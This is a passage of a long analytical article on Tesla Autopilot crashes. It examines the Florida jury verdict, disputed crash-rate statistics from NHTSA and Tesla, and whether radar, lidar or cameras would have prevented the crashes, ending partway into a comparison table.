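The jury heard four theories of why Tesla was at fault. They were that Tesla didn't restrict which roads Autopilot could be used on, monitored drivers too weakly, sold a car that failed to brake or warn the driver, and gave inadequate instructions. Tesla pointed out that nothing shows which of these the jurors accepted. They might have found the emergency braking reasonable and blamed Tesla only for letting McGee use Autopilot on that road. The verdict therefore can't be cited as a finding that Tesla's sensors or detection software were defective.

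The 33% figure is the jurors' judgment of how blame should be divided for one night's crash, and another jury could have divided it differently. It does not mean that Autopilot causes a third of such crashes, or that a better design would have reduced the risk by a third. The arguments about a cover-up may also have influenced the jurors. Cummings told the press after the trial that she thought they had awarded punitive damages because of how Tesla had handled the data.

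Florida law also required the jurors to judge the car by what was technically possible when Tesla built it. The car was a 2019 Model S with radar, so their verdict is not evidence of how well a current Tesla detects a parked car.

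## Was driving with Autopilot more dangerous than driving without it?

The published evidence does not show whether Autopilot made crashes more or less likely overall. Tesla's main reply to these crashes was that Autopilot made crashes less likely, and the company publishes figures in which cars using Autopilot travel several times as far between crashes as other cars. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer even without it, and much of the advantage disappears once researchers adjust for this.

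### NHTSA's 40% figure

For years, the best-known evidence in Tesla's favour was a January 2017 report by the regulator, NHTSA, that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had dropped by almost 40% after they got Autosteer. NHTSA used Tesla's data on 43,781 cars to compare the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed before and after Autosteer was installed. It counted 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation (1.33 per million miles) and 192 in 235.9 million miles after (0.81 per million).

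According to a footnote, these were all the miles the cars travelled, whether or not Autopilot was on. The comparison was therefore between cars with and without Autopilot installed, and could not show what happened when drivers used it.

More seriously, NHTSA's calculation left out some or all of the miles driven before Autosteer was installed for more than half the cars, while still counting the crashes. Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistics firm in Maryland, showed this in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The firm had asked for the underlying data in February 2017. NHTSA refused, arguing that disclosure would harm Tesla competitively, and released the data only in November 2018, after the firm had sued.

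NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last reading before installation and the next one after it. If the two readings matched, NHTSA knew the exact mileage. If they differed, NHTSA ignored the miles in between. If there was no earlier reading, it counted no miles before installation.

| Mileage readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles counted before | Crashes after | Miles counted after |
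|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and they match | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither (NHTSA apparently assumed Autosteer came with the car) | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

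Eighteen of the 86 earlier crashes thus had no matching miles, which pushed up the "before" rate. Without those 18 crashes, the crash rate fell by 22% rather than 39%. The missing miles in the second row matter even more, because they total 2.6 times the miles that NHTSA counted before installation in those cars. The crash rate in that group rose by about 61% if all the missing miles were driven before installation, and fell by about 77% if they were all driven after it.

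Only the 5,714 cars in the top row had complete data. Their crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles.

The "59% more dangerous" figure is too uncertain to replace "40% safer". It is based on only 96 crashes, and a standard approximation puts the rise anywhere between about 4% and 143%. The sample also left out any car wrecked before it could get Autosteer, which makes the crash rate before Autosteer look too low, but some of those early miles came before Tesla had switched on automatic emergency braking (AEB), which would make that rate higher. Quality Control Systems Corp. was itself unsure how far to trust the data, because its statistical model implied that cars driven further were less likely to crash. The firm thought this might be because crashed cars spend time off the road for repairs.

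NHTSA had already called its own estimate "cursory" in 2018. It told Autocar it was reviewing the firm's report "with interest".

### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla has published its own crash figures since 2018. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reports that, for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it. Tesla publishes separate figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives one major collision per 5.1 million miles on FSD, compared with a US average of one per 699,000. By 2026, according to Electrek, Tesla had updated these figures to 5.3 million and 660,000 miles, an eightfold difference.

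Part of that difference comes from what Tesla counts as a crash. In a letter to NHTSA, two US senators complained that Tesla counts airbag deployments for its own cars, but for the national average it counts crashes in which a vehicle was towed (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Many cars are towed after crashes in which no airbag deployed, so this comparison makes the average driver look worse.

The number of miles driven per crash can depend heavily on what counts as a crash. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) uses a study that recorded about 3,500 Americans driving their own cars. Per 100 million miles, they had 27 crashes in which an airbag deployed and 668 that were severe or bad enough to report to the police. The same drivers therefore averaged 3.7 million miles per crash by the first definition and 150,000 by the second. The airbag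 figure is based on only about nine crashes, too few to make it a benchmark for Tesla.

The cars also differ in age and equipment. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that the average US car in Tesla's comparison is more than 12 years old. Many cars of that age have no automatic emergency braking. In Tesla's own data for 2025, people driving Teslas manually with the active safety features had one major collision per 2.0 million miles, about three times the distance per collision in Tesla's national average. Newer cars, different drivers or the definition of a crash could explain that gap, but FSD cannot, because these people were driving manually.

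Tesla's customers are also mostly middle-aged or older, and few are among the youngest drivers, who crash most. Goodall calculated that adjusting for age raised Tesla's reported crash rates by about 11%. This matters for the national comparison but not much for comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot, unless drivers of some ages use Autopilot more than others.

Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids several of these problems, but it's not always clear which Teslas are being compared. Tesla used to divide driving without Autopilot into miles with its active safety features and miles without them. In January 2023 it merged the two and revised its past figures. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) found that the merged crash rate stayed close to the old rate for miles without the safety features.

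For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla originally reported 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 102.2 without. The merged figure was 101.6. Autopilot's apparent advantage grew from 51% to 79%, although the driving had not changed.

This is odd because AEB turns on by default whenever the car starts, and a 2016 survey of several makes found 93% of comparable systems switched on. Goodall considered several ways Tesla might have classified the miles but could not tell which it had used. In Tesla's separate data for 2025, cars without the features covered less than 1% of the manually driven miles, so they should hardly affect a combined average.

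### Adjusting for the type of road

A study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, found that drivers covered 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of their miles without Autopilot. Goodall treated these roads as freeways and used the study of American drivers to estimate that crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads as on freeways.

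Take Tesla's figures for the first quarter of 2021, which were 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 with only the active safety features. If F is the crash rate on freeways, the rate elsewhere is 2.01F, and Autopilot's mix of roads gives:

0.93F + 0.07 × 2.01F = 23.9, so F = 22.3

Americans in the larger study did 28% of their driving on freeways. With that mix of roads, Autopilot's rate would be 0.28F + 0.72 × 2.01F, or about 38.6. The same adjustment raises the rate without Autopilot only from 48.8 to about 49.5, because those drivers already used a fairly typical mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage therefore shrinks from 51% to 22%.

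Over the eleven quarters from mid-2018 to early 2021, the adjustment reduced Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%. In two quarters of 2019, the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot than without.

Even the 10% depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01. If roads other than freeways are more than about 2.3 times as dangerous as freeways, the same calculation gives Autopilot a higher crash rate than ordinary driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety data the company prepared for European regulators, puts the ratio for manual driving in 2025 at about 3.5. With that ratio, Autopilot's crash rate would be about a third higher than that of ordinary driving.

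The 2025 data come from newer cars and use a different definition of a highway, so this isn't good evidence that Autopilot was dangerous. In the study of American drivers, airbag crashes alone were about as common on freeways as elsewhere, which would leave Tesla's original advantage intact, though that result also rests on very few crashes. If other roads are more dangerous, the raw figures exaggerated Autopilot's benefit, but the adjustment doesn't establish whether any benefit remained.

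Driving with and without Autopilot also differs in ways other than road type. Drivers may switch Autopilot off in bad weather, and they often switch it off to change lanes or prepare to leave a freeway, so they handle the riskier moments themselves.

Tesla's newer data on FSD are more favourable and more detailed, separating four classes of road. On highways in North America, the cars had 45% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than when driven manually with active safety features. Across all roads they had 61% fewer, or about 48% fewer if both groups drive the same mix of roads.

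That is a large advantage to attribute to other factors, but Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for weather, traffic or time of day. It also limited the FSD data to cars with its latest hardware and did not state the same limit for the manual group. FSD is a different product from the Autopilot of 2016 to 2019. Because drivers were supervising it, the results do not show how often it would have crashed if nobody had intervened.

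The first results from European customers also show a lower collision rate with driver assistance on. EVWire (2026) reports Tesla's figures for five countries, with no collisions in 26.0 million highway miles on FSD and 88 in 266.8 million miles of manual driving. At the manual rate, FSD would have had eight or nine collisions, so luck is unlikely to explain why it had none. But drivers may have chosen easier trips or conditions for FSD.

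### What independent studies found

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which studies insurance claims, compared Model S cars from 2014 to 2016 with and without Autopilot enabled. According to Quality Control Systems Corp., claims for damage to the owner's car were 13% less frequent with Autopilot enabled, but Autopilot had no significant effect on claims for injuries or damage to other people's property. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Reports Tesla Model S with Advanced Features Have Fewer Physical Damage* (2018) reports that the car's crash avoidance features did reduce those other claims.

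This fits the results for other makes. IIHS (2024) describes studies of BMW and Nissan cars by HLDI and its sister body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Crash avoidance features reduced claims, but partial automation brought no significant further reduction. Claims data don't show what kind of road a crash happened on, so minor collisions in town could have hidden a benefit on motorways.

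Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked at police reports from 17 states. Nissan Rogues with warning, emergency braking and adaptive cruise control had a rear-end crash rate 54% lower than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. For Rogues that also had partial automation, the rate was 62% lower. The difference between these two equipped groups may not have come from the automation, because it was just as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system and its lane centring often doesn't work.

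Something else about the cars or their owners probably explained the differences in crash rates, possibly the headlights. Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights, and the differences were greatest in the dark. A similar difference between cars or their owners could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of Teslas.

The cars in these studies were five to eleven years old, and neither HLDI nor Cicchino could tell whether the system was on when a car crashed. The results don't rule out a benefit from newer systems or from Tesla's, but they suggest that most of the safety of a car with Autopilot may come from features that keep working when Autopilot is off.

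Two studies from 2026 support that view of the basic features. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports HLDI's finding that, in Mazdas from 2015 to 2023, the benefits grew as cars combined more features and got updated versions. The University of Michigan's transport research institute, UMTRI (2026), studied features in General Motors cars that target rear-end, lane-change, pedestrian and other crashes.

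The Michigan team's method does not require mileage data. As GM describes it, the researchers compared crashes that a feature could prevent with "control" crashes that it could not affect. Suppose cars without emergency braking have 100 relevant rear-end crashes for every 100 control crashes, while cars with it have 60. The feature then appears to prevent 40% of those rear-end crashes. A similar study of Autopilot would need data on whether it was on in both kinds of crash.

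### What the federal crash reports can show

Since 2021 NHTSA has required car makers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counts nearly 4,000 reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla owners probably drive more miles with such systems than owners of other makes, so this count does not show that Teslas crash more often. NHTSA does not require makers to report those miles, so a crash rate cannot be calculated from the reports.

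*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) used software to sort crash reports into groups of similar crashes. In the groups dominated by Level 2 cars, mostly Teslas, the automated car was often damaged at the front and the other vehicle at the rear. This fits a failure to brake for traffic ahead. But cars without automation also run into the backs of other vehicles, and the reports contain no comparable sample of those cars.

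Tesla has removed much of the information in its crash reports that would help outsiders investigate further. Lambert found that it had blacked out the crash description in 99.9% of the reports as confidential business information. It also withholds the software version and whether the system was approved for the road. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions.

NHTSA receives the unredacted information, so the redactions limit public scrutiny more than the agency's own. An outsider would need the hidden fields to distinguish a failure to detect a truck from a skid, check whether an update had fixed a problem, or count crashes on roads with cross traffic.

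The public crash reports still show the place, month, time, model and speed before the crash, and journalists have matched some of them to local news. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two reports from October 2025 in which a Model 3 had stopped in a live freeway lane and another vehicle hit it from behind. Both drivers died. The reports confirm that a driver-assistance system was on and that the cars were at 0 mph, but the public versions don't explain why the cars had stopped.

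Some crashes may be missing from the data because Tesla relies on its cars to transmit information, and a severe crash can destroy the transmitting equipment, as happened at Handan in 2016. NTSB (2026) identified a similar problem in its investigation of crashes involving Ford's hands-free system. The safety issues it listed included "inadequate manufacturer awareness" of crashes with partial automation and the lack of any federal requirement to record the data.

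Tesla's own safety figures use a shorter window than the reports, counting a crash against Autopilot or FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before impact. This includes crashes where the system disengaged just before impact, but not those where the driver took over in an emergency ten seconds before it.

### Would a lower average make the missed trucks acceptable?

Even if Autopilot did reduce crashes overall, a rare and deadly kind of failure could have doubled in frequency or disappeared without visibly changing Tesla's figures. Drivers had covered about 3 billion miles on Autopilot by 2020. At the roughly 26 crashes per 100 million miles that Tesla reported for 2018 to 2021, that would mean nearly 800 crashes. The two Florida cars that drove under trailers would account for about a quarter of one per cent of them.

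A count of crashes also doesn't measure how severe they are. If the Williston car had coasted to a stop instead of hitting a utility pole, its airbags might not have deployed, and the collision that killed its driver might not have counted as a crash under Tesla's definition.

Tesla's argument is stronger against withdrawing Autopilot than against changing it. If Autopilot prevented more deaths than it caused, withdrawing it would increase deaths, but Tesla could instead limit where it works. Suppose Autosteer prevents 100 deaths on motorways and causes 10 on roads with cross traffic, a net saving of 90 lives. Limiting it to motorways would still prevent the 100 deaths without causing the other 10, so the net saving doesn't justify allowing it on both kinds of road.

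The answer is less obvious if software that misses fewer obstacles also brakes more often for no reason, which can also kill. To judge that trade-off, regulators would need to know how often each version of the software missed a real obstacle and how often it braked when there was none. A miles-per-crash figure includes neither rate.

Who bears the risk also matters. A driver may accept some danger in return for convenience, but Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car, had no choice. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* therefore adds legal, regulatory and ethical considerations to the technical ones for judging whether an automated vehicle is acceptable.

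## Would radar or lidar have prevented the crashes?

All the Teslas in these crashes had a forward radar, and it prevented none of them. But the radar alone was unlikely to stop the car, because the software discarded most stationary echoes and automatic emergency braking (AEB) acted only if the camera also detected the obstacle. The crashes therefore don't show that radar is useless for this purpose. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would probably have registered most of the obstacles, including the trailers. The car still might not have braked, because software can fail to act on an object that the sensors have detected.

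Even in early research, the choice of sensor was not decisive. The project for NHTSA that ended in 2011 found that radar, cameras and a combination of the two could all reduce or avoid rear-end collisions, but no combination tested worked reliably against crossing traffic.

### From more radar to none

After the Williston crash, Tesla initially relied more on radar. It wrote that the software for its September 2016 plan could access six times as many radar objects with the same hardware. Elon Musk said the company believed the update would have saved Joshua Brown, according to Tech.co.

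Tesla's own post gives a reason to doubt that radar would have prevented the crashes. When a car approaches an overhead sign on a rise, or a bridge where the road dips underneath, the radar echo often looks like an obstacle on a collision course. Satellite positioning is not accurate enough in height to show whether the car will pass underneath, and by the time the slope changes it is too late to brake. Brown's car was coming down a slope towards a trailer whose echo, Tesla said, resembled that of an overhead sign, so the software would have had to brake hard at 74 mph in response to an ambiguous echo. Jeremy Banner's death under another trailer in 2019 gives little reason to think Tesla had solved this problem.

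In May 2021 Tesla began delivering the Model 3 and Model Y in North America without radar, Claims Journal reported, and Musk called radar one of the last "crutches" he wanted to remove. Tesla made the same change to the Model S and Model X in mid-February 2022, according to Motor Authority. In October 2022 it also began leaving out the ultrasonic sensors and using the cameras to estimate short distances instead.

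Tesla also switched off the radar in cars that customers already owned. Its *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023), a bulletin for technicians, covers 2021 and 2022 Model S cars and classifies the matter as unrelated to safety. The cameras did not fully replace the radar at first. Teslarati reproduced a message telling owners who had moved to the camera-only software that Autopilot was limited to 80 mph and could not use the shortest following distance.

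### Was Tesla right that radar made the cars worse?

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, defended the decision at a conference in June 2021. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports his claim that the camera software had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was "starting to contribute noise". According to InsideEVs' summary, he complained that the radar's poor vertical resolution could make the car brake suddenly for a manhole cover or an overpass.

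Musk asked, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" In August 2025 he extended the argument to lidar and claimed that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, could not drive on highways because its sensors disagreed. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing its cars on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel.

Musk has a point if the car brakes only when both sensors agree. In the earlier illustration, each sensor missed 10% of real obstacles, and a car that needed both to agree missed 19%. Removing the radar would have cut the misses almost in half, to 10%. It would also have caused far more false braking unless the camera software had improved a great deal, as Karpathy said it had.

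But software can weigh both sensors' readings instead of relying on one and ignoring the other. Suppose, as in the same illustration, that each sensor flags 90% of real obstacles and 1% of harmless objects. A camera detection then multiplies the odds of a real obstacle by 90. If the radar detects nothing, the odds fall by a factor of about ten, because the radar misses 10% of real obstacles and correctly ignores 99% of harmless objects. Together, the two readings leave the odds about nine times as high as they were before either sensor reported.

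The weights should also depend on the situation. If the radar software discards 95% of stopped vehicles, its failure to report one should hardly reduce the odds that one is there. Tesla's old rule gave the radar a veto in the cases where its software was least informative. That is a good argument for changing the rule, but a much weaker one for removing the radar.

Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, a history of the dispute, describes the robotaxi design of Mobileye, Tesla's former supplier. A camera system runs in parallel with a separate lidar and radar system, and each is intended to be able to drive safely alone.

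### The engineers' objections

Several Tesla engineers opposed removing radar, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. They worried that raindrops or bright sunlight could obscure the cameras, and asked a trusted former executive how to change Musk's mind. The newspaper reported that crashes, near misses and other mistakes increased after the change, citing interviews with nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts.

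The same investigation suggested a commercial motive. Just Auto reports that radar was expensive, supply chains were failing, and Musk was determined to bring the cost down. Tesla therefore had a reason to remove radar even if the cameras were only about as good, though this doesn't make the technical argument wrong.

Green Car Reports notes that complaints to NHTSA about "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for no apparent reason, reportedly rose sharply at about the time Tesla dropped radar. If false braking had come mainly from the radar, complaints should have fallen. But complaint counts are a poor measure, because they also rise with the number of cars on the road and with press coverage. None of these accounts compares crash rates for the same software with and without radar, which would settle the question.

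Not all outside experts opposed Tesla's decision to drop radar. Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell University, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that it made sense because cameras had become much better at estimating depth.

Radar had helped them do so. To train its network, Tesla collected a million ten-second videos containing six billion labelled objects, each with a distance and speed. According to TechTalks, other neural networks produced the labels offline, where they could process each video both forwards and backwards, and Tesla used radar data to check the labels and people to correct them. Engineers then ran the network silently in customers' cars and looked for errors, including cases where the camera and radar disagreed, a check that a fleet without radar can no longer provide. They went through this cycle seven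 times.

### How a camera estimates distance

A camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled, so software has to work out the distance from one image or several.

With one image it relies on learned cues such as perspective, shading and the usual size of things. If the software knows an object's real height, the distance follows:

distance = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ height in the image

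Estimating distance from an object's size in the image requires assuming its real height, and a wrong assumption gives a wrong distance. Leaf Jiang, whose company develops two-camera systems, gave IEEE Spectrum the example of an adult at 50 metres and a child at 25. If the adult is twice as tall, the two look the same size in the image, and software that mistakes one for the other gets the distance wrong by a factor of two.

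Another cue to distance is the point where an object meets the road, because on a flat road a point lower in the image is closer. This cue is harder to use with a trailer, since most of its side hangs above the road. If a camera were 1.3 metres above the road and the trailer's lower edge were at 1.1 metres, software that mistook this edge for the point of contact with the road would place the trailer at 6.5 times its true distance. A trailer 50 metres away would seem to be 325 metres away. However, a trained network uses many cues at once, including the truck's wheels, and nobody has shown that Tesla's software made this mistake.

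With two cameras, software can use geometry instead. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one:

distance = focal length in pixels × gap between the cameras ÷ shift in pixels

Because the shift shrinks with distance, a fixed error in measuring it matters more and more:

distance error ≈ distance² × error in the shift ÷ (focal length in pixels × gap between the cameras)

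The camera assumed earlier, with an image 1,200 pixels wide covering 50 degrees, has a focal length of about 1,290 pixels. If the software can measure the shift between their images to within half a pixel, two such cameras 10 centimetres apart give an error of about 10 metres at a distance of 50 metres. At 100 metres the error is four times as large. The object's image shifts by only 1.3 pixels at that distance, so an error of half a pixel either way could put the object anywhere between about 72 and 164 metres away.

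| Method | Error at 50 m | Error at 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, assuming a 10% error in the object's size | 5 m | 10 m |
| Two cameras 10 cm apart | About 10 m | About 39 m |
| Two cameras 1 m apart | About 1 m | About 4 m |
| Lidar, assuming a timing error of one nanosecond | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |

*The figures are illustrative and do not describe a particular car.*

Weinberger thought Tesla probably relied on learned cues, because its forward cameras are too close together for the geometric method.

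A moving car can also compare images taken at different times. An object straight ahead grows in the image as the car approaches, and its size in the image divided by its rate of growth gives the time to collision, even if its real size is unknown. But the growth is slow at first. At 100 metres and 67 mph, a car's rear that appears 25 pixels wide grows by less than one pixel in a tenth of a second. Software therefore needs several frames to measure the growth, which is a handicap when an obstacle has only just appeared. Miller describes the same problem in the camera-guided Mercedes cars that Ernst Dickmanns built in the 1990s, which coped badly when another car cut in suddenly.

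Errors of this size probably mattered less in the Autopilot crashes than the failure to register the obstacle. A car at 70 mph that judged a trailer to be 110 metres away instead of 100 would start braking about a third of a second late, whereas the car at Williston did not brake at all.

### What lidar and newer radar would add

A lidar sends out a short pulse of laser light and times the reflection:

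distance = speed of light × time taken ÷ 2

A lidar pulse takes 667 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to reach an object 100 metres away and return. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres, whether the object is near or far. The lidar repeats this measurement in many directions to build a three-dimensional cloud of points.

Lidar helps greatly with stationary obstacles. If its pulses are a tenth of a degree apart, they land about 17 centimetres apart at 100 metres. Roughly 80 of them would hit the rear of a car, and about 1,600 would hit the side of a trailer like the one at Williston. Software can use these points to find a three-metre-high surface across the road, even if its training data included no pictures of trailers. It can also distinguish that surface from an overhead sign without using the Doppler shift, because the points give the surface's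 height.

A lidar used only to detect things in the road doesn't need a map. Karpathy objected that lidar systems depend on detailed maps, which are expensive to build and keep up to date for every road. That is a reasonable objection to robotaxis designed to rely on such maps.

Price was a better objection to lidar at the time. Fortune (2016) reported after the Williston crash that lidar had until very recently been far too expensive for a production car. Miller gives a price of more than $75,000 for an early automotive unit in 2007 and about $500 for some units at production volumes by 2020. It would be unfair to fault Tesla for leaving lidar out of a car it built in 2015, but the cost argument has since become much weaker.

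Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it and low sun interferes with it less than with a camera. In October 2026 Musk said the main obstacle to running Tesla's robotaxis later at night in Austin was avoiding hard-to-see pets, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, calls this a textbook weakness of cameras, which need light and contrast.

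Fog is harder for lidar, because water droplets scatter laser light as well as ordinary light. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, described a Phoenix dust storm in which lidar could identify a pedestrian while the cameras recorded almost nothing, according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026). Miller, however, lists rain, snow and fog among lidar's weaknesses and considers radar the sensor for such weather. Both accounts can be true if bad weather impairs lidar less than cameras. When a Waymo car encountered dense fog in San Francisco, it pulled over and suspended the trip.

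Imaging radar is designed to combine radar's tolerance of weather with a sharper picture. It uses many more transmitting and receiving channels than the radar in the crashed Teslas, and measures height as well as direction. A beam 1 degree high covers 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, compared with almost 10 metres for the small antenna assumed earlier. That is narrow enough to separate a stopped car from a gantry above it. It might also have distinguished the Williston trailer from an overhead sign, though the software would still have had to allow for the slope of the road.

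Tesla has built such a high-resolution radar, and InsideEVs reported in 2023 that new cars with the latest computer had one. Miller writes that Tesla fed the radar's output into the driving software, but TeslaMagz quotes Musk as saying that the radar "just can't compare" with cameras and that the company turned it off.

Waymo keeps all three kinds of sensor. Dolgov accepts that cameras could match a human driver and would be a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product. Autopilot was such a product, so this concession is relevant to it. But he objects to using cameras alone when nobody is driving, because "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Another Waymo executive, Srikanth Thirumalai, made a similar case to Mathews (2025) for safety under all conditions, in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*. Waymo has a commercial interest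 in this argument, as Tesla has in the opposite one.

### Detecting an object without naming it

To deal with unfamiliar obstacles, Tesla uses a different kind of camera software called an occupancy network. It introduced the software in 2022, when it began removing ultrasonic sensors.

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small blocks and combines the images from all the cameras to estimate the probability that each block is filled. If the blocks in the car's path are probably full, the car can brake without needing a classifier to name the object. Tesla had attempted something similar with the "ground plane" function it described in 2016 and the "Driveable Space" function it added after the Mountain View crash.

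In principle, this addresses the failure to recognise the side of a trailer at Williston and Delray Beach, the crushed crash cushion at Mountain View, and perhaps the angled fire truck at Culver City. It also removes the need for the radar confirmation that the ground-plane function had required.

An occupancy network cannot detect a fire truck hidden behind an SUV or make up for a camera blinded by the sun. Because it learns from examples, a strange enough object or unusual light can still cause errors. Its distance estimates are also uncertain because it has to infer surfaces from camera images, whereas lidar measures them directly.

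### What the comparisons show

In July 2025 the Chinese car media company Dongchedi published the largest public comparison. It closed a real highway and put 36 cars through up to six dangerous situations, with other vehicles driving nearby. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes the situations, three of which closely resemble the crashes of 2016 to 2019. In one, the car ahead left the lane and revealed a stopped car. In another, set at night, a truck stood partly in the lane, much as the road sweeper reportedly had at Handan. In the third, an unlit car was parked across two lanes.

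The two Teslas, which used only cameras, each passed five of the six situations. The Model X failed at a construction zone and the Model 3 hit a dummy boar, so both passed the three situations that resemble the older crashes. InsideEVs' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China's Toughest Test Yet* lists BYD, Xiaomi, Xpeng and Huawei among the lidar-equipped competitors that did worse. A Leapmotor C10 with lidar drove into the back of the truck.

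This is strong evidence that lidar does not guarantee a good result and that cameras can be enough for a stopped vehicle on a clear night. It is weaker evidence about which sensor is better, because the cars also had different software. The tests did not include heavy rain or fog, where cameras should do worst.

Each car attempted each situation only once, according to *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025). A car with a 50% chance of passing each situation would pass at least five of six about one time in nine, so a single high score is weak evidence. Two high scores from the same maker are stronger evidence, but in Dongchedi's nine city scenarios the Model X passed eight and the Model 3 only five. Critics also said the conditions were poorly controlled and alleged that people had interfered with some runs or blocked sensors. Dongchedi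 replied that the results applied only to the specific scenarios and were not a ranking.

The American YouTuber Mark Rober got the opposite result in March 2025, when he drove a Tesla on Autopilot and a car with lidar towards child-sized dummies and other obstacles. The Tesla hit the dummy in artificial fog and in a heavy spray of water, then drove through a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The lidar car stopped each time.

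Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot instead of Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD), that Autopilot had switched off just before the car reached the wall, and that the lidar's manufacturer had supplied the other car. He also made too few runs to measure how often either car would fail. The wall fairly demonstrates the physics, since a lidar measures a flat surface where a camera records a road, but drivers are unlikely to meet such a wall. The fog and water tests are more relevant to real driving, though they have little bearing on the crashes of 2016 to 2019, because no official account lists fog or heavy rain as a cause.

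Researchers can compare sensors more fairly by testing models on the same recordings. Models tested on nuScenes, a public set of driving scenes, get a combined score out of 100 for how well they find objects such as cars and pedestrians and estimate their position, size and speed. In 2022, the camera-only model BEVFormer scored 56.9, while BEVFusion, which combined cameras with lidar, scored 72.9. The camera-only StreamPETR reached 67.6 in 2023, so better software closed much of the gap in a year.

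The remaining difference is not a direct measure of crash risk. The benchmark penalises a model for placing a car a few metres from its true position, an error that may not matter for emergency braking. It also covers only cars within about 50 metres, which is less than the distance Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) needed to stop a car from 70 mph.

Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) gave the Tesla Model S 94% for "safety backup", the highest of nine cars, but only 30% for "assistance competence", the lowest by a wide margin. The low score points to another weakness, which had less to do with avoiding collisions than with how the system and the driver worked together.

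### Cars that had lidar and still crashed

On 18 March 2018, five days before the Mountain View crash, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car had lidar and radar as well as cameras.

The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. Hard braking could have stopped it in about 25 metres. But the software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it changed the category it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore failed to detect that she was moving into the car's path.

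When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing hard braking. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's computer was driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Better sensors would have made almost no difference. Uber's car had lidar and several seconds of good measurements, but it failed at classification, tracking and the decision to brake. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off as Tesla's between missed obstacles and false braking, and lidar did not remove it.

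Waymo's cars have had less serious collisions. In May 2024 one of its empty cars hit a utility pole in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo recalled 672 cars to fix software that had underestimated the harm of hitting the pole. In 2025 it recalled about 1,200 cars after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

A lidar can easily detect a pole, so the error there was in how the software judged the object. Chains may also be hard to detect. At 20 metres, pulses a tenth of a degree apart land 3.5 centimetres from each other, so many would pass above or below a chain one centimetre thick. Much still depends on the software that interprets the sensor data, though this doesn't mean Waymo was wrong to use those sensors.

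### Which sensor could have changed each crash?

The table assumes a car with the same driver, speed and route, but with a modern sensor and software that brakes for a solid object in its path. Its conclusions depend heavily on that assumption, because Tesla had not designed its emergency braking for several of these situations.

| Crash | Sensor most likely to have helped | Would it have changed the outcome? |
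|---|---|---|
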